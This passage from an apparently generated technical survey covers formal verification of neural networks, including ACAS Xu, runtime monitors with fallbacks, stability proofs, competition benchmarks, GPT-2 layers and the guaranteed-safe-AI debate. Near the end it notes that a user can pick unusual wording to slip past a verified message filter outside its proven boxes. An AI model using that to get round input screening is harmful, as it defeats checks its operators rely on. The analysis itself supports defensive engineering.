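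DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier, went through all the boxes in about 15 minutes. The complete solvers Reluplex and Planet then took 48 to 63 hours, depending on the networks, to check the boxes DeepPoly had left undecided. DeepPoly quickly proved the property where the advisories had very different scores. The difficult boxes were in areas where the system orders a turn, so the complete solvers were most useful where a wrong advisory would be most dangerous.

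Published figures disagree on what share of the boxes the verifiers proved. Damour and colleagues store each failed box in 24 bytes and report 4.1 kB for networks with 50 units per layer, which is about 170 failed boxes, or 0.06% of the total. Christensen and colleagues quote 162 kB from the same work, which would be 6,750 failed boxes, or 2.2%. The verifiers therefore proved between 97.8% and 99.9% of the boxes.

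The memory figures conflict too. Christensen and colleagues report that the networks take 122 to 218 MB, although a network with six layers of 50 units needs only 53 kB. Pagetti (2023), one of the designers, says replacing the table with networks reduces the memory from 4 GB to 3 MB. Even 218 MB is less than 6% of the table's size.

This design needs both the proofs and the fallback. The networks alone would sometimes contradict the table, and without the proofs nobody would know where to use the table instead. The check module only has to locate the current inputs, not judge whether an output looks wrong, so it can't miss a known fault unless the sensors are inaccurate.

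But the developers may not have needed the complete solvers for this reduced problem, because they could have assigned every undecided box to the table. Even if DeepPoly had proved nothing, a list of all 304,000 boxes would take only 7.3 MB, plus their table entries. With five inputs, each box needs 40 bytes, so a list of all 36.8 million would take about 1.5 GB, and complete verification could save a useful amount of memory. At the same speed, though, the solvers would need at least 240 days of computing, which the developers would have to spread over many machines.

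The guarantee is also narrow. Damour and colleagues argue that slower aircraft would get similar advisories most of the time, but they did not prove this. Some of the near-collisions that Bak and Tran found involved two very different speeds. The hybrid also reproduces any fault in the table, and Boniol and colleagues showed that such tables can violate the standard properties. The proofs compare only the advisories, but the full system also needs the scores.

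### Recent results from a grid-point monitor

Christensen and colleagues give more recent figures for simplified horizontal and vertical systems, using a grid-point check. Their backup table stores single points instead of boxes.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Average share of grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
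| Memory for the backup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

At the grid points, this monitor catches every error and raises no false alarms, because the backup table lists exactly the points where the network is wrong. It switches to the backup at 0.35% of grid points in the horizontal system and 2.23% in the vertical one. Every grid point counts equally in these percentages, so the share of flying time spent on the backup could be quite different.

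Almost all the memory in the vertical system goes to the backup table, which uses about 280 bytes per entry. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a simple binary format with 17 bytes per entry would reduce the whole system from 223 MiB to about 20 MiB. But they also estimate that the real ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states in each part, compared with 53,792 in theirs. If the networks were still wrong at 0.35% of points, and each entry took 21 bytes to allow for two more inputs, the backup table would need about 88 MB per part. With 40 parts, that is 3.5 GB, close to the size of the table the networks were supposed to replace. More compact storage would help, but the backup table could still be large in the real system even if it is small in the simplified one.

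### What a 99% monitor achieves

Most learned components have no reference table, so their monitors must rely on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusual input or a disagreement with another sensor. These monitors miss some faults and raise some false alarms.

Suppose a network gives one output a second, and one output in 100,000 is unsafe. Without a monitor, the network produces an unsafe output about every 28 hours. If a monitor catches 99% of them and the backup always works, one gets through about every 116 days. That is still about 3.6 × 10^-4 failures per hour, 360,000 times the limit of 10^-9. If the backup also fails in 1% of the cases where it takes over, the monitor and backup together reduce failures by a factor of about 50 instead of 100.

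The monitor also reduces the amount of testing the network needs. If the system is limited to 10^-9 failures per hour, and it has a perfect backup and a monitor that catches 99% of the network's failures, the network itself can fail at a rate of 10^-7 per hour. Showing that it meets this rate takes about 110 billion tests without a failure, instead of 11 trillion without the monitor and backup.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the monitor catches the network's real failures at the same rate as it caught failures in its own tests. This often won't be true, because the same conditions can cause both to fail. Suppose 10% of unsafe outputs occur in fog, where the monitor catches only half of them, and it catches 99% of the others. It then misses 5.9% overall, and reduces failures by a factor of 17. Repeated checks don't necessarily help either. A monitor that checks once a second will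 check ten times during a ten-second dangerous situation, but it may well miss the danger every time if the inputs hardly change.

False alarms reduce the time the network is available. The table assumes that the backup keeps control for a minute after each one.

| False alarms per output | Average time before a false alarm | Share of time the network has control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.8 hours | 99.4% |
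| 0.1% | 17 minutes | 94% |
| 1% | 100 seconds | 63% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about one alarm in 100 would be genuine in this example. A pilot or driver who has to respond to the alarms may start to ignore them.

A monitor can make a car with a reliable network more dangerous. Suppose the backup stops the car in its lane, and each stop has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a crash. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would cause about 3.4 unnecessary stops an hour, and so 3.4 × 10^-5 crashes an hour. If only one in a billion of the network's outputs is unsafe, it produces 3.6 × 10^-6 unsafe outputs an hour, so the monitor would cause about nine times as many crashes as it could prevent.

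### Whether a fallback makes the proof unnecessary

A developer who can verify the monitor and the backup can use the Simplex argument to show that the system is safe without proving anything about the network. A proof about the network would then add little to safety. It could still show that the network rarely triggers the fallback, but testing can usually measure that well enough.

Retraining is also much simpler in a Simplex system. The developer has to measure again how often the backup takes over, but the safety argument stays the same. In the hybrid ACAS Xu, new weights can put the errors in different boxes, so the developer has to run the verifiers again after every retraining.

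However, some systems have no single fallback action that is always safe. A delivery robot can usually stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and every ACAS Xu advisory is dangerous in some encounter. An ACAS Xu backup therefore has to select the right advisory for each encounter, which is why Damour and colleagues used the table. If a backup can always do this and fits on the hardware, the developer may not need the network.

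There may also be too little time to switch to the backup. In the encounters that property 3 of ACAS Xu covers, the aircraft are less than a second from meeting, which is too late for even a perfect backup to help. The monitor would have to intervene much earlier, when the network's advisory may still look harmless. Doing that correctly requires determining which states are recoverable, which can take as much computation as a closed-loop proof.

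In vision systems, the monitor may also depend on the information it is supposed to check. If a network estimates the gap to the vehicle ahead from a camera, a monitor that uses the same estimate will classify the gap as safe whenever the network does. The monitor needs a separate measurement, for example from radar. If no other sensor can supply one, the monitor can only check whether the image looks unusual, and the developer again has to consider detection rates and false alarms.

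### When the fallback is the cheaper route

For a small controller whose weights will not change, a proof will often take less work than a runtime fallback. Proving a set of properties like those for ACAS Xu takes a few hours of computing, whereas a fallback may require two new pieces of software developed to a high assurance level, plus a switch and perhaps another sensor. The fallback takes less work if the aircraft or vehicle already has a certified backup, or if a simple action such as braking is safe in almost every situation.

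A runtime fallback is also likely to take less work if the network is too large to verify or the developer retrains it often, as long as a few reliable measurements are enough to determine whether the backup can still recover. The developer should estimate how often the backup would take over before choosing a fallback. If the backup would be in control a third of the time, the network may not improve performance enough to justify either the fallback or the proof.

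## Applications outside aviation

Researchers have also used complete verifiers on networks for controllers, power grids, databases and cars. The table gives the results Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN on eight benchmarks from the 2026 competition. No other tool settled more properties on any of them.

| Application | Parameters | Free inputs | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
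| Stability of a quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Power flow in electricity grids | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Object recognition by indoor robots | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
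| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Not published | Not published | 34 | 16 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN's developers proposed the quadrotor benchmark themselves and helped to create the one for databases and video, so they knew these problems well. But Vibecheck, from a different team, did equally well on the quadrotor and settled 184 of the 194 database and video properties.

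### What a stability proof has to establish

A stable controller always brings a system back to a goal state, such as a drone hovering level. To prove stability, developers use a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state. If x is the current state and x′ is the next one, two conditions must hold:

V(x) > 0 everywhere except at the goal, where V = 0

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

Here κ is a small positive number. If κ is 0.01, V falls by at least 1% at every step, so less than 1% of its starting value remains after 500 steps.

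Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train a neural controller and a Lyapunov function V together. The formula for V guarantees that it is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so the verifier only has to check that V decreases as the system runs and that the system can't leave the region where this has been proved.

For this, they choose a box B of states and a limit ρ. The set S contains every state in B where V is below ρ. If the second condition holds throughout S and no step from S leaves B, a system that starts in S stays there, because V can only fall. This property is called forward invariance. V then shrinks towards zero, so the system approaches the goal.

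Most complete verifiers accept boxes as input regions, but the shape of S depends on V. Yang and colleagues therefore have the verifier check that, for every state in the box B, either V is at least ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is in B.

Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box B, and certified only the largest set of the form V < ρ that fits inside it. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the state has two coordinates between −1 and 1, each step multiplies both by 0.9, and V is the sum of their squares. The system converges from anywhere in the square, but the earlier methods certify only the circle inside it, which is 79% of the area. With six coordinates, the equivalent ball would fill 8% of the box. The older requirement was also too strict for the quadrotor. During training, an attack could always find a state in B where V did not fall,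 so the requirement was never met and could not be verified.

### Why one missed state matters

Suppose a robot on a track moves according to x′ = x + 0.1u, where x is its distance from the goal and u is the network's output. The output is negative at every distance except 0.5, where it is zero. If V(x) = x², V falls everywhere except at x = 0.5.

A test that picks random states will practically never pick exactly 0.5. But if the output shrinks gradually as the robot approaches 0.5, a robot that starts anywhere beyond 0.5, such as at 0.8, slows down and never gets past 0.5.

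Simulating whole runs would expose this fault at once. Other faults are harder to find this way because only a few starting states lead to them, or because they take longer to appear than the simulation lasts. A proof about a single step also covers every later step, so it guarantees stability for an unlimited time, which no finite set of simulations can do.

The guarantee does not hold if the verifier skips part of the region. Yang and colleagues found that the code for DITL, an earlier method based on mixed-integer programming, had missed some regions of the box when verifying a simplified hovering aircraft with six state variables. They report that the corrected code failed on this system. The original run hadn't proved that the aircraft was stable, although it may have been.

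### How the cost grows with the number of variables

Yang and colleagues report these verification times for their own controllers:

| System | Variables | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state measured | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, full state measured | 6 | 1.1 hours |
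| Quadrotor with a distance sensor | 8 | 8.9 hours |

When the sensors don't measure the whole state, a second network estimates the rest. The verifier must then cover every combination of true state and estimation error, so measuring only the pendulum's angle doubles the number of variables.

Going from two variables to eight increased the time almost a thousandfold. If this trend continued, ten variables would take several days, but this estimate is rough because it is based on only five very different systems. Newer software should be faster, because Clip-and-Verify sped up control problems that, according to Kaulen and colleagues, were also Lyapunov problems.

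States near the goal are especially hard to verify because the Lyapunov function V and its required decrease both shrink to zero there. Even a slightly loose bound then makes the proof fail. Yang and colleagues changed α,β-CROWN's splitting rule to favor splits at the goal state.

The competition's quadrotor benchmark avoids the difficulty because its rings leave out the goal and the states around it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* uses the same kind of ring for an oscillator with two state variables. But a proof for a ring doesn't cover the region inside it, where the system could settle away from the goal or overshoot it and leave the region. A developer who needs convergence to the goal has to analyse that region separately.

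### What testing missed, and what the proofs leave out

On the quadrotor rings, NNV found 9 of the 12 violations and PyRAT found 8. With only NNV's results, a developer would have 71 rings without a known counterexample, including three where the property is false. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck identified all three and proved the property on the other 68, a clear gain over searching for counterexamples alone.

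The gain depends on an accurate model of the system. Yang and colleagues assume that only the starting state is uncertain, so their proofs don't cover a gust of wind or a noisy sensor. But their pendulum result doesn't rely on an unrealistically strong motor. In the version where the controller measures only the angle, the motor can supply at most a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. Earlier studies, which assumed the controller knew the full state, allowed over eight times that torque.

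### Safety certificates

A safety certificate also relies on forward invariance, but the system doesn't have to reach a goal. It only has to stay out of danger. The control barrier function h for the braking car is an example. The car is safe if two statements are true:

1. Wherever h is zero or more, the car is not touching the vehicle ahead.
2. Wherever h is zero or more, the controller's next action keeps it at zero or more.

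In the cersyve benchmark, the certificate is a neural network, and each property combines these two requirements over a whole box of states. The benchmark merges the certificate, the controller and the equations of motion into one network so an ordinary verifier can handle them.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT settled all 12 cases. α,β-CROWN needed less than 3 seconds for each of its six proofs, none of which fast bounds alone could find.

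SuperSimple's gradient attack and SobolBox's sampling each found all six violations in the faulty certificates, so a complete verifier added nothing in those cases. The verifier was useful for the other six certificates, where it showed that there were no violations to find. Twelve cases are too few to show how often an attack would miss a faulty certificate.

### Power grids

Grid operators have to decide how much each power station generates. The AC optimal power flow problem is to meet demand at the lowest cost without violating physical laws or overloading equipment. Researchers train neural networks to predict the solution, but the prediction may violate these constraints.

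The competition's power benchmark asks how badly. Each network has two components. The first is a ReLU network that takes the demand across the grid and predicts a solution. The second calculates how far that solution violates one of four kinds of constraint:

- the power entering and leaving each junction must balance
- power lines must stay within their limits
- generators must stay within their limits
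- voltages must stay within their limits

The property is that the violation never exceeds a given threshold for any demand close to a known example.

The second component uses sines, cosines and squares, so fixing the modes of the ReLUs no longer makes the problem linear. The verifier has to keep splitting until its bounds on the curved functions are tight enough, and it might never finish if the worst violation were exactly equal to the threshold. α,β-CROWN still settled 68 of the 69 properties, with an average time limit of ten minutes per property. NeuralSAT settled 48 and PyRAT 40.

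The benchmark's creators chose the thresholds to resist a simple attack, not to meet a grid operator's requirements, so the proofs may mean little for a real grid. The creators also say that the changes in demand they used don't exactly match physical laws.

A more basic reason to doubt that an operator needs these proofs is that the second component consists of formulas a computer can evaluate in a moment. The operator can apply them during operation to each prediction for the actual demand, and run a conventional optimiser whenever the violation is too large. This runtime fallback has a reliable monitor and works for any demand, not just demand close to the examples.

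With this check in place, an unsafe prediction only adds some computing time. A proof would matter more if there were no time to run the optimiser, because then every prediction would have to be good enough.

### Databases and video streaming

The benchmark for computer systems, nn4sys, contains 11 networks that do three jobs:

- **Learned indexes** (two networks) predict where a database has stored a record, given its key.
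- **Cardinality estimators** (four networks) predict how many rows a query will return, so that the database can choose a fast way to answer it.
- **Bitrate controllers** (five networks) choose the quality of a video stream.

The properties bound the prediction error. For the second and third jobs, some properties also require that a larger input never produce a smaller output. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties within time limits that averaged under two minutes.

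A learned index's error limit determines how far around the predicted position the database has to search. If a prediction is off by more than the limit, the database may report that a record is missing when it isn't.

A database holds a finite number of keys, so a developer can run the network on each one and record the largest error. Checking a million keys would take 46 seconds at the speed an ACAS Xu network runs on a desktop processor. A proof would also cover keys that nobody has stored, which matters for queries such as "all orders placed after noon". The database can handle these queries without a proof by checking the neighbouring keys and widening the search if the answer isn't between them, so a bad prediction slows the query without making the answer wrong.

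A poor cardinality estimate only slows a database query, and a poor choice of bitrate only makes a video blurry or makes it stall, so statistical testing is usually enough for both. For video, the tests should simulate whole sessions, because each choice of bitrate affects how much video the player has buffered when it makes the next choice.

The proofs for learned indexes also apply only to substitutes for the original design. That design uses a tree of small networks in which the first network's prediction determines which one runs next. Verifiers couldn't conveniently handle this switch, so the benchmark uses one larger network instead.

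### Robots

In the MetaRoom benchmark, an indoor robot has to recognise the same object after its camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The tools α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright each settled 99 of the 100 properties. In the benchmark's examples, a property typically covers a range of 20 micrometres, so covering one metre along a single direction would take 50,000 properties.

The properties are also stricter than necessary. The camera moves or turns along only one axis, so the real images form a single sequence. But each property lets all 5,376 pixel values vary independently between their lowest and highest values in that sequence, so it also covers many images that no camera position would produce.

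A robot seems to gain little from these proofs. At half a metre per second and 30 images a second, it moves about 17 millimetres between images, over 800 times the 20-micrometre range that one property covers. If it misidentified an object only within one such range, it would probably make the mistake in one image at most, and comparing several images would correct it. The mistake matters more if the robot is standing still or if an attacker controls its position.

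### Cars

The benchmark with images of a vehicle ahead joins two networks. One generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and the other estimates the distance from the image. Each property requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the 21 properties and found 12 of those 20 false.

This check would be useful before using such a generator in place of a camera, as Katz, Corso and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft. But a proof shows only that the two networks agree, and both could be wrong about how a real vehicle looks at that distance.

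The traffic sign networks show that high accuracy does not guarantee robustness. Two of the three classify over 95% of German test signs correctly. The benchmark tests whether their answers stay the same when each pixel changes by up to a fixed amount. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any of them.

The search was harder than usual because these networks round intermediate values to +1 or −1. The rounding function is flat except for one jump, so its gradient gives an attack little information. Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples and PyRAT only one. A complete verifier was therefore good for finding faults here, although it never completed a proof.

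In object detection, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties of a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used detector. Each property requires that at least one of the network's boxes still identify the original object when the image changes slightly. A network can satisfy these properties and still detect objects that aren't there, which could make a car brake for no reason.

The cruise control results show how close some verdicts can be. α,β-CROWN claimed 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples for the 50 properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each claimed 32 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, α,β-CROWN must have disagreed with each of the other tools on at least one property, claiming a proof where the other tool claimed a counterexample, but none of the three received a penalty.

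The competition's tolerance for near misses would explain this, so a developer should treat such a property as undecided. Ladner and colleagues don't yet describe the network or the properties, so it isn't clear what the 34 proofs would mean for a driver.

### Which results needed a complete verifier

The number of parameters explains little about which benchmarks α,β-CROWN could settle. It proved properties of database and video networks with up to 37 million parameters, but none for traffic sign networks with fewer than 2 million. The control networks have at most six free inputs, while the robot networks have thousands that each vary very little. In all these cases, the benchmark's creators could also write the requirement as a few inequalities.

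Methods that need less computation than complete verification would work as well or better for the power grid, database and video networks, and a braking fallback would often be enough for cruise control.

Controllers that must remain stable are the strongest case for complete verification, although not all of them need it. For a pendulum with two state variables, a developer could check the Lyapunov condition on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 states and use a proven limit on how fast the condition changes to cover the gaps, though the region near the goal would still need a separate argument. For the quadrotor with eight variables, a grid with only 100 values per variable has 10^16 points, and checking them all at 100 million evaluations a second would take about three years, compared with the 8.9 hours α,β-CROWN took.

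A conventional controller might avoid the need for neural network verification. Engineers already have rigorous methods for certifying linear and polynomial controllers, so a neural controller has to perform noticeably better to justify the extra work of verifying it. But according to Yang and colleagues, sum-of-squares optimisation, one of the main methods, can't handle the quadrotor's distance sensor because the sensor's readings don't follow a polynomial formula.

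All of this evidence comes from benchmarks and simulated prototypes. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Ladner and colleagues report that anyone has deployed one of these verified networks or that a regulator has accepted one of the proofs. None of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe involves a medical device. A developer in one of these fields can expect to find a capable verifier, but should ask the customer or regulator how much weight they would give a proof before committing resources to one.

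## Language models and other large networks

Complete verifiers can't yet analyse a whole language model, even the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. But one complete verifier settled every property in a competition benchmark for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A network's size therefore matters less than which operations it performs and how many of its inputs can vary.

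### Transformers in the 2026 competition

Language models use the transformer architecture, which divides its input into pieces called tokens. Attention layers compare the tokens with one another, and the results determine how much information passes between them. In a vision transformer, the tokens are square patches of an image.

The competition's two vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters each. To keep them verifiable, their creators used only two or three layers. They also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales values differently for every input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step after training. One network divides an image into four patches and the other into 16, so each attention unit makes 16 comparisons in the first and 256 in the second. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens and compares each with itself and all earlier ones, so each attention unit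 makes up to about 525,000 comparisons.

Each of the 200 properties requires the predicted class to stay the same when every colour value changes by up to 1/255. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them within 100 seconds each, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. The claim that ACT proved all 200 remains unconfirmed. Both networks misclassify about 40% of unaltered images.

Attention is hard to verify partly because it multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input. Splitting a ReLU leaves two linear cases, but no finite number of splits makes a product linear. If x and y vary over ranges of widths a and b, the tightest convex relaxation of x·y can be wrong by up to ab/4. For x and y between −1 and 1, the error is up to 1. Halving both ranges gives four cases with an error of up to 0.25 each, and reducing the error to 0.01 for this one product takes 100 cases. A verifier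 may never finish if the margin is exactly zero, as with the curved functions in the power-grid networks, so a tool that is complete for ReLU networks is not strictly complete for transformers.

### Why a network with 138 million parameters was easier

VGG-16, an older image classifier, has more parameters than the smallest GPT-2, but α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The table compares this result with three other benchmarks.

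| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image generators with distance estimators, some using vision transformers | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The VGG properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 colour values in the image. A single pixel has three colour values, so the effective input dimension is at most three. Each of the roughly 3.2 million units in VGG-16's first layer takes input from a 3 by 3 square of pixels, so changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of them, or 0.02%. The other units in that layer have fixed values, so the verifier never has to split on them. The affected area grows in later layers, but the changes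 may be too small to make many units unstable.

Ladner and colleagues don't report the number of pixels for each property or how far the colour values can change, so their result doesn't show that a verifier can prove VGG-16 robust to a noticeable change across a whole image.

### Checking GPT-2 one layer at a time

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies formal verification to parts of GPT-2. Researchers often try to understand a language model by training a simpler network to stand in for part of one layer. Few of its units are active at once, and every unit has a human-readable label. The labels are informative only if the simpler network computes nearly the same thing as the part it replaces.

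For one layer, with original computation g and replacement r, the property is:

|g(h) − r(h)| ≤ δ in every output, for every internal state h in the region

Ladner and Althoff build the region by collecting the states that rephrased versions of a sentence produce at that layer and taking their convex hull. A binary search with an incomplete verifier finds the smallest δ that the verifier can prove, while an attack searches for the largest difference it can reach. The true worst difference lies between these two values.

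An exact method would close this gap, but most of the replacements would still be inadequate. In later layers, the attack alone found differences that Ladner and Althoff consider arguably too large for meaningful interpretation. Retraining with the verifier's bounds helped more, reducing the proven difference at layer 6 by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active labels could be proven to survive rephrasing.

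Verifiers can't yet follow a set of sentences through the full model, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate region for each layer, and these proofs don't connect the layers. A rephrasing they didn't include may produce a state outside the region, where the proof doesn't apply.

Memory is one obstacle to scaling verification further. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that standard implementations must hold the weights and the coefficients of the relaxation on a single processor. GPT-2 represents each token by 768 numbers, so a 20-token sentence has 15,360 values per layer. A table of coefficients linking every value in one layer to every value in another takes about 0.9 GB. For 1,000 tokens, the table takes 2.4 TB, a hundred times the memory of the graphics processor that α,β-CROWN used in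 the competition. The paper adapts methods for training large models to spread the work over several processors, which allows larger problems but doesn't tighten the bounds.

NeuralSAT's developers are also working on language models. Their 2026 paper *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, cited by Ladner and colleagues) works towards an "abstract domain" for large GPT models. An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as boxes, that a verifier uses to enclose every value a network could compute. Such methods are usually incomplete unless the verifier can also split the problem into cases.

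### Which properties a language model could satisfy

Even with a fast enough verifier, a developer would need a property worth proving. Nobody knows how to write "never gives dangerous advice" as inequalities over a model's outputs. A developer can easily specify that the predicted next token must stay the same when someone rephrases the input, but Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2 changed its prediction in 21% of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym. Developers can find these counterexamples without a verifier, and many may be harmless because two different words can begin equally good answers.

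Proving a property of a whole answer is harder still, because the model produces one token at a time and takes each new token as part of its next input. A proof about a 100-token answer would have to cover 100 successive runs of the network.

Text has one advantage over images in that a sentence has a finite number of rephrasings. If ten words each have five acceptable versions, there are about 9.8 million combinations. At an assumed 1,000 sentences per second, a developer could run the real model on all of them in under three hours and get an exact result for those sentences. With 20 such words, the same check would take about 3,000 years.

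### The argument over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want much broader proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that AI systems come with quantitative safety guarantees. The approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects on the world, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. Developers would have to demonstrate safety for systems above certain thresholds of risk or capability. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this could be feasible without making the systems uncompetitive.

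*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) disputes that an AI system's effects on the physical world can feasibly be verified. It argues that physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete symbolic rules, and that even if they did, accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard to collect. If this is right, exact verification of the network would add little, because errors in the model of the environment would outweigh any looseness in an incomplete verifier's bounds.

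Supporters of provable safety accept many of Dickson's specific points, including that engineers rarely use formal methods today. They reply that more capable adversaries will make proofs more necessary, and that AI systems will make proofs much easier to produce. After reasoning models such as R1 and o3 appeared, they predicted that automated theorem proving would soon be powerful and widely available.

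Better theorem proving would reduce the computation needed to find a proof, but it wouldn't supply the missing data about the world. It also may not make every network verifiable. Most computer scientists believe that two classes of problem, NP and coNP, are different. If they are, some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof. Like worst-case running times, this result doesn't show how long the proofs for a particular trained network would be.

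The supporters' case is stronger for proofs about software that an AI system writes. A proof that a program meets its specification is valid regardless of which model wrote it or how large that model is. If the result is inconclusive, the developer can reject the program and ask for another. Hardware designers already use proof selectively, verifying small components and running random tests on the larger design. One proof that a circuit divides double-precision numbers correctly took 7.5 hours.

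In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop verified software. But he doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety, partly because a plan to build verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. He also thinks some proposals that depend on predicting biology are far beyond the state of the art. Proving software correct can still remove faults that an attacker or a misbehaving AI system might exploit. Neither verified software nor a broader guarantee requires a complete verifier for the language model itself, since any sound proof would suffice.

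### Verifying a small filter instead

A developer can leave the language model unverified and put a small classifier in front of it to screen incoming messages. The safeNLP benchmark tests this idea with two networks. One detects questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other detects medical queries. Each has 30 inputs, 128 hidden ReLU units and two outputs, for a total of 4,226 parameters.

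The benchmark's creators prepared each property in four steps:

1. Take a sentence that the filter should recognise.
2. Generate variants by changing characters or words, or by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
3. Convert each variant into 30 numbers, called an embedding, with the help of a separate language model, Sentence-BERT.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all these embeddings, and require the filter to recognise every point in it.

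α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 properties, with a limit of 20 seconds each, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. SuperSimple's fast bounds missed 257 of those proofs, so complete verification added a lot here at little cost.

The proofs start from the embedding, so they don't cover Sentence-BERT. It is a transformer with millions of parameters, so a proof that started from the text would involve all the difficulties of verifying a language model. A new rephrasing may have an embedding outside the box, where the filter could give any answer.

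The risk depends on how many variants the developer uses to build the box. Suppose there are n of them, a new variant comes from the same source, and the 30 numbers vary independently. Each number in the new variant then falls between the smallest and largest of the old values with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), so all 30 do with probability ((n − 1)/(n + 1))³⁰.

| Variants used to build the box | Chance that a new one falls inside |
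|---|---|
| 20 | 5% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 94% |

Real embeddings won't vary independently, so these figures are only a guide. They also don't apply to a user who deliberately chooses unusual wording to get past the filter.

The boxes can also be too large. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and most of them probably don't correspond to any sentence. The 662 counterexamples therefore don't show that 662 sentences have a rephrasing that the filter misses. To check whether a sentence does, the developer would have to look for actual text whose embedding is close to the counterexample.

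The properties also do not limit false alarms. A filter that flagged every message would satisfy all 1,080, so the developer still has to measure how often the real filter blocks ordinary messages.

A developer can run the filter on each variant used to build the box, so the proof is useful only for new wordings whose embeddings fall between the old ones. Before relying on the proof, the developer should collect new rephrasings and count how many fall inside proven boxes. If most fall outside, testing the whole filter, including Sentence-BERT, on real messages would be a better use of time.
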